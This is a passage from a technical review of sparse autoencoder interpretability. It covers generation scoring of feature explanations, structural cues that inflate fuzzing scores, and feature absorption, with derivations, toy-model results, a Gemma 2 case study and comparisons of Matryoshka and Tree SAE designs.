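In generation scoring, a language model reads only the explanation and writes texts that should activate the feature, and the experimenter measures the fraction that do. Because the texts are chosen for the concept and not for the feature's activity, this fraction estimates $P(F \mid C)$, the feature's recall. The method doesn't require searching a corpus, even for rare concepts.

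EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 explanations of features in a GPT-2 dictionary, and found that a significant fraction of the explanations failed to produce activating text. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for explanations from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels, tested on two layers in each of three language models. The default explanations had a generative accuracy of between 16% and 38%, compared with 19% to 54% for explanations by GPT-5 and 27% to 58% for those from a model that He and colleagues had trained for the task.

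These differences can't come from the features, because rewriting a label doesn't change when a feature fires. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as coding syntax related to web development. A text written from that label, about a button on a web page, did not activate the feature. The explanation by He and colleagues named the programming language Dart and its core library, and a text written from it activated the feature strongly. The first text failed at least partly because the Neuronpedia label was much broader than anything the feature tracked.

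He and colleagues used generated text both to train and to test their explainer. In training, they scored each explanation by the highest activation among the texts generated from it. One text that strongly activates the feature is enough for a high score, even if the feature does not activate on any of the others, so the training signal does not reward recall.

The main weakness of generation scoring is that the generated texts may not represent the concept well. EleutherAI notes that a model asked for texts containing "stop" might write only examples with "don't" and none with "won't". If a model tends to write typical cases, the test will overestimate recall for a feature that misses unusual ones.

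*FADE* (2025) uses generation as one of four metrics and warns that methods relying on a single metric can be misleading. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) adopts the same four. For two of the others, a model rates how well each text matches the description, from 0 to 2, and the experimenters discard every text rated 1. This makes the labels cleaner, but it could also hide missed cases, because borderline texts may be where a feature is most likely to fail to activate. Tian and colleagues measure a feature's recall without writing a description first, which lets them check features that already have high explanation scores.

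### Structural cues in fuzzing items

High scores may also be possible without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. The activating examples were 17-token windows, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on firing and on silent examples, was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations.

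The runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in silent examples were in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%. A second rule used only the number of marks, not their positions, and reached 96.9% accuracy.

The language models did not necessarily rely on these cues. On the 16 items per model where the middle-token cue and the correct answer disagreed, the models rarely followed the cue, but 16 items are too few to settle the question. In a separate simulation test with 49 features, Chen compared scores on the stored windows with scores on windows cut at random positions. Scores were lower on the random windows, but both sets of scores ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73), and the test did not show that the cue had changed their order.

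The finding weakens fuzzing as evidence of a feature's precision, since a high score is weaker evidence if a rule can reach it without the explanation. It is not evidence that the features have low recall. Removing the cues would not make fuzzing a test of recall. Chen proposes copying the pattern of marks from firing examples to silent ones, but the marks in a silent example would still fall on arbitrary tokens. The judge could then reject a missed case because of its odd marks and be counted as right, as in the intruder test.

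EleutherAI's original version could not reveal cases the feature missed, because its negative examples were texts on which the feature did fire, with the wrong tokens marked. *SAEBench* avoids this problem because its windows have no marked tokens, but it still depends on ten random windows to reveal any missed cases.

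## How feature absorption removes cases from a coherent feature

The calculations so far mostly let a feature miss cases at random. In real dictionaries, many missed cases have a cause, which Chanin and colleagues identified and called feature absorption. It can occur when one concept is a special case of another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is its child. If a dictionary has a feature for each, the "short" feature can represent both concepts if its decoder direction includes the parent's direction. The "starts with S" feature can then fail to fire on "short" without making the reconstruction any worse.

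| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption, fires on | every word that starts with S | "short" |
| Without absorption, adds | the S direction | the "short" direction |
| With absorption, fires on | every word that starts with S, except "short" | "short" |
| With absorption, adds | the S direction | the "short" direction and the S direction |

Absorption lowers the loss because only one feature fires on "short" instead of two. It also occurs outside spelling. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once the dictionary has separate features for them. Everything that still activates the quantities feature is a number, so its exemplars are as coherent as before.

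### The derivation

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in a simplified setting. Let $v_p$ and $v_c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Ignoring all other concepts, the model's activation is $v_p + v_c$ on "short", $v_p$ on other words that start with S, and 0 on everything else. The dictionary has one feature for each concept and no bias terms. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

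| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's feature | $v_p - \delta v_c$ | $v_p$ |
| Child's feature | $v_c$ | $v_c + \delta v_p$ |

With $\delta = 0$ there is no absorption, and with $\delta = 1$ it is complete. To find how strongly the parent's feature fires on "short", multiply its encoder weights by the activation:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((v_p - \delta v_c) \cdot (v_p + v_c)\big) = 1 - \delta$$

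The cross terms vanish because the directions are perpendicular. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Input | Probability | Parent's feature | Child's feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_p + v_c$ | $p_{11}$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)v_p + v_c + \delta v_p = v_p + v_c$ |
| $v_p$ | $p_{10}$ | 1 | 0 | $v_p$ |
| 0 | $p_{00}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The child never occurs without the parent, so there is no fourth case. The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, because the child's feature adds exactly as much of the parent's direction as the parent's feature leaves out. Only the sparsity term changes. The expected sum of the two activations is

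$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The loss multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, so any positive penalty, however small, favours complete absorption.

In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so $p_{11}$ = 0.05 and $p_{10}$ = 0.20. For these rates, the formula gives:

| $\delta$ | Sparsity loss (before multiplying by $\lambda$) | Recall of the parent's feature | Precision of the parent's feature |
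|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 100% |

The parent's feature loses the 5% of inputs that contain the child, which is a fifth of its cases. Recall falls all at once when $\delta$ reaches 1, because until then the feature still fires on these inputs, if only weakly. Precision stays at 100% because the feature never fires on anything that lacks the parent concept.

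In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises, which the standard autoencoder does not allow. If its length is fixed at 1, the child's feature must fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ instead of 1 to add the same vector. The sum on "short" is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls as $\delta$ rises, from 2 to about 1.41. The argument therefore still holds, but the gain is smaller. With the toy model's rates, complete absorption would lower the loss from 0.30 to 0.27 instead of 0.25.

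A more serious limit is that the proof only shows that the absorbed dictionary beats the others in the family of weights defined by $\delta$. It leaves open whether a dictionary outside this family does better, and whether training will end up in the family.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that the features of any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming a family. It does so for an idealised problem where each input's feature activations can take any non-negative values instead of coming from an encoder. The condition implies that an optimal feature never fires only when another is active. Without absorption, the "short" feature would violate this condition, because it fires only when the "starts with S" feature does.

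For two features, the condition uses one feature's activation, shifted to have mean zero and scaled so that silence corresponds to −1. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie in the range this quantity covers while the other feature is silent. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Without absorption, the child's feature is always silent when the parent's is, so the range is the single point −1. The condition would then require the two directions to be identical, but they are perpendicular, so the dictionary can't be optimal.

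With complete absorption and the toy model's rates, the child's feature fires on some of the inputs where the parent's doesn't, and the range runs from −1 to 19. The decoder directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, and −0.71 is within the range, so the condition holds. It also holds with the roles reversed. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't prove that the absorbed dictionary is the best one. But the condition does rule out the dictionary that a human reader would prefer, without assuming any particular alternative.

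*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links absorption to partial minima of the training loss, where training can settle because changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. The paper's theorem assumes that the parent is present exactly when at least one of its children is, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' setting the parent can also occur alone.

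### What training finds in toy models

Chanin and colleagues tested whether training produces absorption on artificial activations, where they knew the true directions. They chose four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. They trained a dictionary of four features, with the usual L1 penalty, on 100 million sums of these directions.

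When the four concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered each one with a feature that had the right decoder direction and fired on the right inputs. Chanin and colleagues then made a single change to the data, so that the second concept occurred only together with the first, though still in 5% of inputs. In a dictionary trained on this data, the first concept's feature still had the correct decoder direction, but it no longer fired when the second concept was present. The second concept's decoder direction combined both concepts. The features for the two remaining concepts were as accurate as before.

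This is good evidence that the hierarchy causes the absorption, because nothing else differed between the two runs. It also fills part of the gap in the proof, since training could have produced other weights but produced this pattern.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. In a further experiment, Chanin and colleagues also found it in a batch TopK dictionary, which has no such penalty and keeps only the largest activations in each batch, with an average of $k$ = 2 per input. Of the 12 concepts, the parent was present in 40% of inputs, its child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of inputs. Absorption probably occurred because an input contains an average of 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 concepts, slightly more than the dictionary can represent separately. If one feature covers both parent and child, the average number of features needed falls to 1.9, which is within the limit.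 Complete absorption would greatly reduce recall here, because the parent's feature would fire on only 40% of the inputs that contain the parent.

### Partial and soft absorption

In these experiments every concept had a fixed strength of 1 whenever it was present. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, absorption became partial, meaning that the parent's feature often still fired alongside the child's, but weakly:

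| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Activation of parent's feature | Activation of child's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's feature adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so when the parent is stronger than this ratio implies, the parent's own feature has to supply the difference. Because this correction is small, it adds less to the sparsity penalty than representing the two concepts separately would.

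The derivation accounts for these numbers. If the parent has strength $a$ and the child has strength $b$, the encoder weights give the parent's feature an activation of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - \delta b)$$

With $\delta$ = 0.78, this is 0.22, 0.12 and 0 for the last three rows. In the version with decoder directions of length 1, the child's feature has an activation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}$, or 1.27.

Partial absorption also occurred when the hierarchy was imperfect. In another run, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent's feature fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when both were present, so $\delta$ was only about 0.33. Stronger absorption would have made the reconstruction worse whenever the child appeared alone, because the child's feature would have added more of the absent parent's direction.

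The threshold for firing determines whether a partially absorbed case counts as missed. If any positive activation counts, the feature misses only the last row of the table. With a threshold of 0.25, it misses all three rows that contain the child. Partial absorption is easier to detect from exemplars than complete absorption because the affected texts still activate the feature weakly. They can appear in a sample from the lowest deciles, though not among the top-ranked exemplars.

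The formula also implies that a stronger child makes the parent's feature weaker, even when both features fire. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this "soft" absorption. They looked for it in six types of dictionary, trained on image activations from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and from the decoder of Gemma 4, which processes both text and images. For five of the types they had to infer the hierarchy, so they treated one feature as the parent of another if it was active in at least 90% of the cases where the other fired, giving more weight to strong activations. This rule excludes most pairs with complete absorption.

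For the remaining pairs, they used two measures. The first is the share of images on which the parent's feature fires at least as strongly as the child's, when both fire. The second is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child, across images where at least one child fires. A "tennis" feature, for example, should fire more strongly on images where the "tennis racket" or "tennis serve" feature fires more strongly. Ordinary TopK dictionaries scored low on both measures. Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn nested levels of detail, showed less of the complete form of absorption but remained prone to the soft form.

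This suggests that a rule requiring parent and child to fire together would not be enough to prevent absorption. However, the two measures are indirect. Low correlation could also mean the strengths of the two features are unrelated, and a parent can fire more weakly for a good reason. For example, Grandien and colleagues describe an image of an egg, where a model may have higher confidence in the egg than in the chicken it came from. Unlike Chanin and colleagues in the toy model, they didn't have the true strength of each concept, so they couldn't check how strongly the parent's feature should have fired.

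### Features 6510 and 1085

To study absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose presence they could verify for every word, so they chose the word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt containing a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They trained a probe for each letter, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled concept from activations, on the model's activations at the new word. For each letter, they picked the feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a collection released by Google DeepMind.

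No dictionary had first-letter features that classified words as well as the probes did. The probes and dictionaries used the same activations, so if a probe correctly classifies a word by its first letter and the feature doesn't fire, the activations contained the information but the dictionary didn't assign it to that feature.

In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, feature 6510 was the best match for "starts with S". Its F1 score of 0.81 implies a recall of at least 68%, the recall it would have if its precision were perfect. The feature fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could name its first letter.

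Feature 1085 fired instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so its exemplars suggest a feature for a single word. But its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. On "short", feature 1085 was about five times as active as feature 6510 typically is on the words it fires on, so it added about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 typically does.

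A similar direction doesn't prove that the model uses that part of the feature. Chanin and colleagues therefore ran two ablations, experiments in which they set a feature's activation to zero. They measured how this changed the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. They also added back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so that using the dictionary did not itself change the output.

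1. They ablated each active feature in turn. Removing feature 1085 lowered the measure by more than 6, while removing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5.
2. They removed the component along the probe's direction from feature 1085's decoder direction, leaving the rest of the feature intact, and ablated it again. It no longer had a significant effect.

The first ablation shows that the model's answer on "short" depended on feature 1085. The second shows that it depended mainly on the "starts with S" component of the feature's direction. The rest of the direction, which should identify the word, had little effect, so it is unlikely that the answer depended on the feature because the model has to identify a word before it can spell it.

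This is strong evidence of absorption for one word in one dictionary. The prompt asked for a first letter, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on first-letter information in ordinary text. But feature 6510 is not an isolated case, because Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested.

### Why the exemplars of 6510 look complete

Feature 6510 does not activate on "short", so no exemplar is ever chosen because of this word, even from the lowest decile. A reader will see "six", "stone" and "sister" marked, correctly conclude that the feature responds to words that start with S, and have no reason to suspect an exception.

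An exemplar chosen for another S word could still happen to contain "short", unmarked. If "short" makes up one token in 10,000, twenty exemplars of 32 tokens would contain it about 6% of the time. The reader would also have to notice the missing mark. The chances are better for S words as a whole, because they are common. A reader who checked every unmarked S word in the exemplars would in effect be measuring recall on a small sample. This check is possible only because the concept is frequent and easy to recognise in individual words. For a concept such as "harmful request", an exemplar would rarely contain a second, unmarked case.

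Reading the exemplars of feature 1085 doesn't help either. They all contain "short", so the natural label is "the word 'short'". This label accurately describes when the feature fires, but it omits the first-letter information that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Someone with the labels for both features would assume that the first-letter information for "short" comes from feature 6510. If they switched off 6510 to remove information about the letter S, the model would still have that information for "short".

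### Absorption without a strict hierarchy

In the toy model, the feature that absorbs the parent's direction responds to a true child of the parent concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, question whether this happens in real dictionaries. They examined first-letter features in 36 dictionaries for a Gemma model and found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 of them. They argue that if absorbing features were children, they should fire only on tokens where the parent's feature also fires, but none of the 7,067 met this condition.

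That count is weaker evidence than it appears, because an absorbing feature fires where the parent's feature doesn't, so absorption itself reduces the overlap between the two sets. The other finding is stronger evidence because it compares absorbing features with the concept instead of with the parent's feature. In the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which absorbing features fired didn't start with the letter.

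In one dictionary of about 4,000 features, the main feature for S, number 3477, had a recall of 77% and missed 682 of the test tokens that start with S. Other features absorbed 486 of these, and feature 2108 alone absorbed 306. Feature 2108 fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. So the concept "contains 'st'" overlaps with "starts with S" but is not a child of it. On tokens such as "stasis", which fit both concepts, feature 2108 fires and feature 3477 does not.

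Absorption can be complete even when the two concepts often occur apart. The toy model with imperfect co-occurrence produced only partial absorption, so it doesn't fully explain such cases. Such absorption also makes gaps harder to predict. A reader guessing which words feature 3477 misses might think of individual words like "short", but would be less likely to think of a pair of letters.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also looked at why the parent's feature doesn't fire. In a TopK dictionary, either its score on the token isn't positive, or the score is positive but not among the $k$ largest. With $k$ = 20, the parent's feature had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only the child's feature fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. The encoder therefore responds to the parent concept on most of these tokens, but other features have higher scores. With $k$ of 80 or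 more, the median rank of the parent's feature was between 500 and 2,900, far below the cutoff. These gaps differ from the ones that Huang and colleagues found in features close to the cutoff, and a slightly larger $k$ would not close them.

Across all the dictionaries, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main feature missed. Many of the rest were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", whose first letter the model itself represents only weakly.

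### When one shared feature is cheaper

The word "absorption" has a different meaning in Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*. They ask when a dictionary should represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with a single feature for fruit. In their model, each child's direction is $v_p + \alpha r_i$, where $v_p$ is the shared direction of the family, $r_i$ is a direction specific to that child, and $\alpha$ sets how distinct the children are. All these directions are perpendicular and of length 1. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions. (Here $k$ counts the children present, not the features that a TopK dictionary keeps.)

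The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for each active feature. There are two ways to represent the input:

- With one feature per child, the reconstruction is perfect and $k$ features fire, so the cost is $\lambda k$.
- With one shared feature, only one fires, but the parts specific to each child are lost, so the cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$.

The shared feature is at least as cheap when

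$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For three children and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The threshold falls as more children are present at once. With only one child present, the shared feature is never the better choice, because it saves no activations and still loses detail.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues call the use of the shared feature "parent absorption" and acknowledge that Chanin and colleagues use the term differently. The two kinds of absorption have almost opposite effects on recall. A shared fruit feature fires whenever any fruit is present, so it has full recall for "fruit" but doesn't distinguish apples from pears. In Chanin and colleagues' sense, the specific feature remains and the general one stops firing on some of its cases. The alternative in *HiPACE*, one feature per child, resembles complete absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense, because each child's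 decoder direction includes the family's shared direction.

The formula also covers only these two pure strategies, but Zhang, Yuan and colleagues point out that a dictionary can contain both a shared feature and features for the children's specific parts. In simulations, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings, but the simulations compared only those two strategies and didn't train a dictionary. When they trained TopK dictionaries, the switch occurred about where they expected in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a mixture of the two strategies.

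The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues specified in advance that their first test would require a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's estimated threshold and how often one feature dominated its members, but they found +0.41. They attributed the failure to differences in family size and developed a new measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the family and its individual children. On families they had not used to develop it, the correlations were in the predicted direction, at −0.605 for layer 6 and −0.914 for layer 11. However, they used a different version of the measure for each layer, and they estimated the threshold from family size instead of the number of children present at once. The results support a link between family structure and the dictionary's directions, but they don't test the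 threshold in a language model.

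## How common absorption is and which training choices change it

The example of "short" shows that absorption happens in a real language model, but not how often. Chanin and colleagues therefore defined an absorption rate that they could measure on hundreds of dictionaries. It is the share of words for which a letter's own feature does not activate and some other feature supplies the first-letter information.

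### The absorption rate

For one letter in one dictionary, the calculation has five steps:

1. Find the letter's main features. Train a probe that can use only the single most useful feature, then allow it a second, a third and so on. An extra feature counts as a main feature if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens on which all the main features are silent but which a full probe, with access to the whole activation vector, classifies correctly. If there are more than 200, pick 200 at random.
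3. For each of these tokens, estimate how far the model's score for the correct letter would fall, relative to the other letters, if each active feature were set to zero. Chanin and colleagues used integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids rerunning the model for every feature.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the full probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
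5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the full probe classifies correctly, its true positives.

The first step allows for dictionaries that split a letter between features, such as one for capital L and one for lower-case l. Without this step, every word with a capital L would look like one that the lower-case feature wrongly failed to fire on.

For example, if the full probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S and the main features miss 300 of them, recall on those tokens is 70%. If 80 of 200 sampled misses pass the fourth step, about 120 of the 300 are absorbed, which is an absorption rate of 12% of the 1,000 tokens. Absorption then accounts for 12 of the 30 percentage points of lost recall. The remaining misses have some other cause or failed the thresholds.

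Chanin and colleagues chose the two thresholds by inspecting examples, and "short" passes both easily. They expect similar results from any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any lead threshold between 0.5 and 3.0. When they compared the correct letter with the strongest of the other letters instead of their average, the curve had almost the same shape. Comparisons between dictionaries are therefore fairly reliable, although the rate itself depends on the definition.

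That level is probably too low, for two reasons that Chanin and colleagues give. If two features both help supply the letter, neither may exceed the other by 1.0. And if a main feature fires even weakly, the token never gets past the second step, so partial absorption doesn't count. By this measure, their toy model with imperfect co-occurrence would have had an absorption rate of zero.

The measure also stops working past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, so it can't cover the last eight of the model's 26 layers. The answer comes after the word in the prompt, so the model has to move the letter information from the word's position to the answer's position, which it does at around layer 18. Ablating a feature at the word's position in later layers has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the feature has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in these layers,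 but ablation can't confirm it.

### The SAEBench version

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure that works at every layer, so they dropped the ablation. They also wanted to count partial and shared absorption, because these made up most of the cases they inspected in some dictionaries.

Their version looks at how much each active feature adds along the direction of the full probe. This contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the component of its decoder direction that points the same way as the probe. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main features, and $A$ the total from other features whose contribution is positive. If $M$ is less than the amount of the probe's direction in the model's own activation, the token's score is

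$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise it is zero. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the full probe classifies correctly. (Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this number, so that higher is better.)

The derivation with $v_p$ and $v_c$ shows how the two measures differ. On "short", the parent's feature contributes $1 - \delta$ and the child's feature $\delta$, so the token's score is simply $\delta$. In the toy model, the child is present in a fifth of the parent's cases. Assuming that the child's feature passes the ablation thresholds, the results would be:

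| $\delta$ | Original absorption rate | SAEBench score | Recall of the parent's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The middle row has absorption by the newer measure but no missed cases, so the score can't be read as a loss of recall. It is still useful for finding where the dictionary stores information about the letter.

The method allows a minimum cosine similarity and a minimum contribution, but Karvonen and colleagues set both so low that they exclude nothing. If the main feature supplies 90% of the letter's direction and ten unrelated features happen to supply 1% each, the token scores 10%. The calculation doesn't check whether the model uses those small contributions. This rate may therefore overstate absorption, unlike the original rate, which understates it.

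The SAEBench score also differs from recall on real text because its test tokens come from the model's vocabulary and each counts once, however often people use it. If the feature for tokens starting with T missed only "the", the score would hardly change, even though "the" is the most common word in English.

### Width and L0

Chanin and colleagues computed the original rate for Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They also trained their own dictionaries on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. All of them showed absorption, including the TopK ones. The rate varied widely between letters and had no obvious trend across layers, but it was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0.

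Karvonen and colleagues ran something closer to an experiment on absorption than Gemma Scope, which was not designed as one. They trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs on the same text in the same order, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Absorption again fell as L0 rose. It grew with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. Absorption also grew with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million features, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

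Both effects fit the mechanism. A low L0 allows few active features, so training more strongly favours using one feature where two would otherwise be active. A wider dictionary has room for more specific features, and the word "short" needs its own feature before that feature can absorb the S direction. Width also improves reconstruction and raises explanation scores, and a low L0 tends to make features easier for people to interpret, so optimising for these qualities tends to increase absorption. Better reconstruction at a given L0 does not reliably indicate less absorption. Of the seven designs, Gated reconstructed activations better than P-anneal but had consistently more absorption.

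Raising L0 reduces absorption, but across Gemma Scope, first-letter recall rose while precision fell. Absorption can explain part of the low recall at low L0, but not the low precision at high L0. When a feature for words starting with S fails to fire on "short", that doesn't make it fire on words starting with other letters.

The F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 varied by letter. It was the lowest available for rare letters such as Z and around 30 to 50 for others. A dictionary has only one L0, so no setting can suit all its concepts.

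The best setting also depends on the use. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change which letter the model named as a word's first. They set the feature for the real first letter to zero and raised the feature for a different letter to its usual strength. This worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150, and better in the narrower dictionaries. In the best cases, from layers 7 to 9, it often succeeded, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, which the averages did not show. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off the feature for S does nothing to a word whose S comes from another feature. But they did not test whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

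Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise across all their measures. This is sensible general advice, but absorption still occurs in that range.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

If the training objective causes absorption, changing the objective may do more than adjusting width or L0. The best-tested change is the Matryoshka design, named after nested Russian dolls. It arranges the features in groups and requires the first group to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the whole dictionary. With $L$ groups, and $\hat{x}_t$ for the part that group $t$ adds, the reconstruction loss is

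$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\| x - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t \Big\|_2^2$$

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, trained a version with four groups of 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 features. The first group has to approximate every activation without the other 23,040 features. It has too few features for each word to have its own, which should favour general concepts.

The two-feature derivation shows why this discourages absorption. (The calculation is an illustration, not a result from the papers.) Put the parent's feature in the first group and the child's in the second. On "short", the first group has only the parent's feature to work with. If this fires at full strength, the squared error of the first group is 1, because the child's direction is missing. If it is silent, the error is 2. For intermediate values, it is $1 + \delta^2$. With the usual L1 penalty, the loss on "short" is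 then

$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(2 - \delta)$$

This is smallest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, provided $\lambda$ is below 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent's feature would still fire at 95% of its full strength on "short", so it would miss nothing. In an ordinary dictionary, however, the minimum is at $\delta = 1$ for any positive penalty.

The same calculation shows two limits. The best $\delta$ is small but not zero, so weak absorption is still worthwhile. If the parent and child are in the same group, the first reconstruction can use both features, and the original incentive for absorption returns. Practical versions often use TopK instead of an L1 penalty, which changes the benefit of absorption but not the error from leaving the parent's direction out of the first reconstruction.

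Measurements broadly agree that Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption. They had the best absorption scores in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B, which reported a 30% to 40% advantage for hierarchical designs on its clearest measures. Cao and colleagues trained Matryoshka and TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 small and also found less absorption in the Matryoshka ones. But Matryoshka dictionaries often lost their lead on the SAEBench measures above an L0 of 200. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, the measures that depend on labelled concepts, including absorption, showed substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small may not represent spelling reliably enough for the absorption test.

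The main drawback of Matryoshka dictionaries is poorer reconstruction. Below an L0 of 100, they reconstructed Gemma's activations less well than four of the other six designs, though the gap shrank between 100 and 500. Grandien and colleagues report results for images, using dictionaries of about 6,100 features with an L0 of 64. They tested two ways of nesting. One nests the width, as above, and the other nests the sparsity by reconstructing the activation from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. The table gives the share of variance that each reconstruction leaves unexplained.

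| | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| Matryoshka, nested width | 10.7% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% |

The Matryoshka dictionaries leave practically no more unexplained than TopK does on CLIP, but between 7% and 14% more on the other two models. Part of this gap could come from the learning rate, which Grandien and colleagues set five times higher for TopK.

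Nested width gave mostly abstract features with no clear ordering from general to specific, which suggests that it reduces absorption partly by learning fewer specific features. With nested sparsity, a specific feature and a general one fired together more often, and it was the only design whose hierarchies regularly went beyond two levels on CLIP. The small remaining $\delta$ in the calculation may help explain why soft absorption persisted in both designs, though the calculation is far simpler than either.

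### Forcing the parent to fire

A more direct remedy is to forbid the pattern. In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, each feature below the top level has an assigned parent, and it can fire only if the parent does:

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_c$ is the child's activation before the rule applies, and the star marks the final values. The loss is the same nested sum as in a Matryoshka dictionary. If the "short" feature is a child of the "starts with S" feature, it cannot fire in place of its parent, so complete absorption between the two is impossible.

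On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features and an L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs showed about as much absorption as Matryoshka dictionaries. They showed less at a width of about 6,000 and about the same at 49,000. They also reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK dictionaries, so lower absorption doesn't require the poorer reconstruction of the Matryoshka design.

One possible reason the strict rule doesn't reduce absorption further is that it applies only to assigned pairs of parent and child features. Training doesn't specify that "short" belongs under "starts with S", so if the feature for "short" has another parent, or none, it can still absorb the S direction. Pairs are assigned during training by moving features that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have a large reconstruction error. Halfway through, any features that remain inactive move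 to the top level, where no rule restricts them. Even so, Cao and colleagues report that their dictionaries contain more dead features than other designs, which they attribute to the rigid structure.

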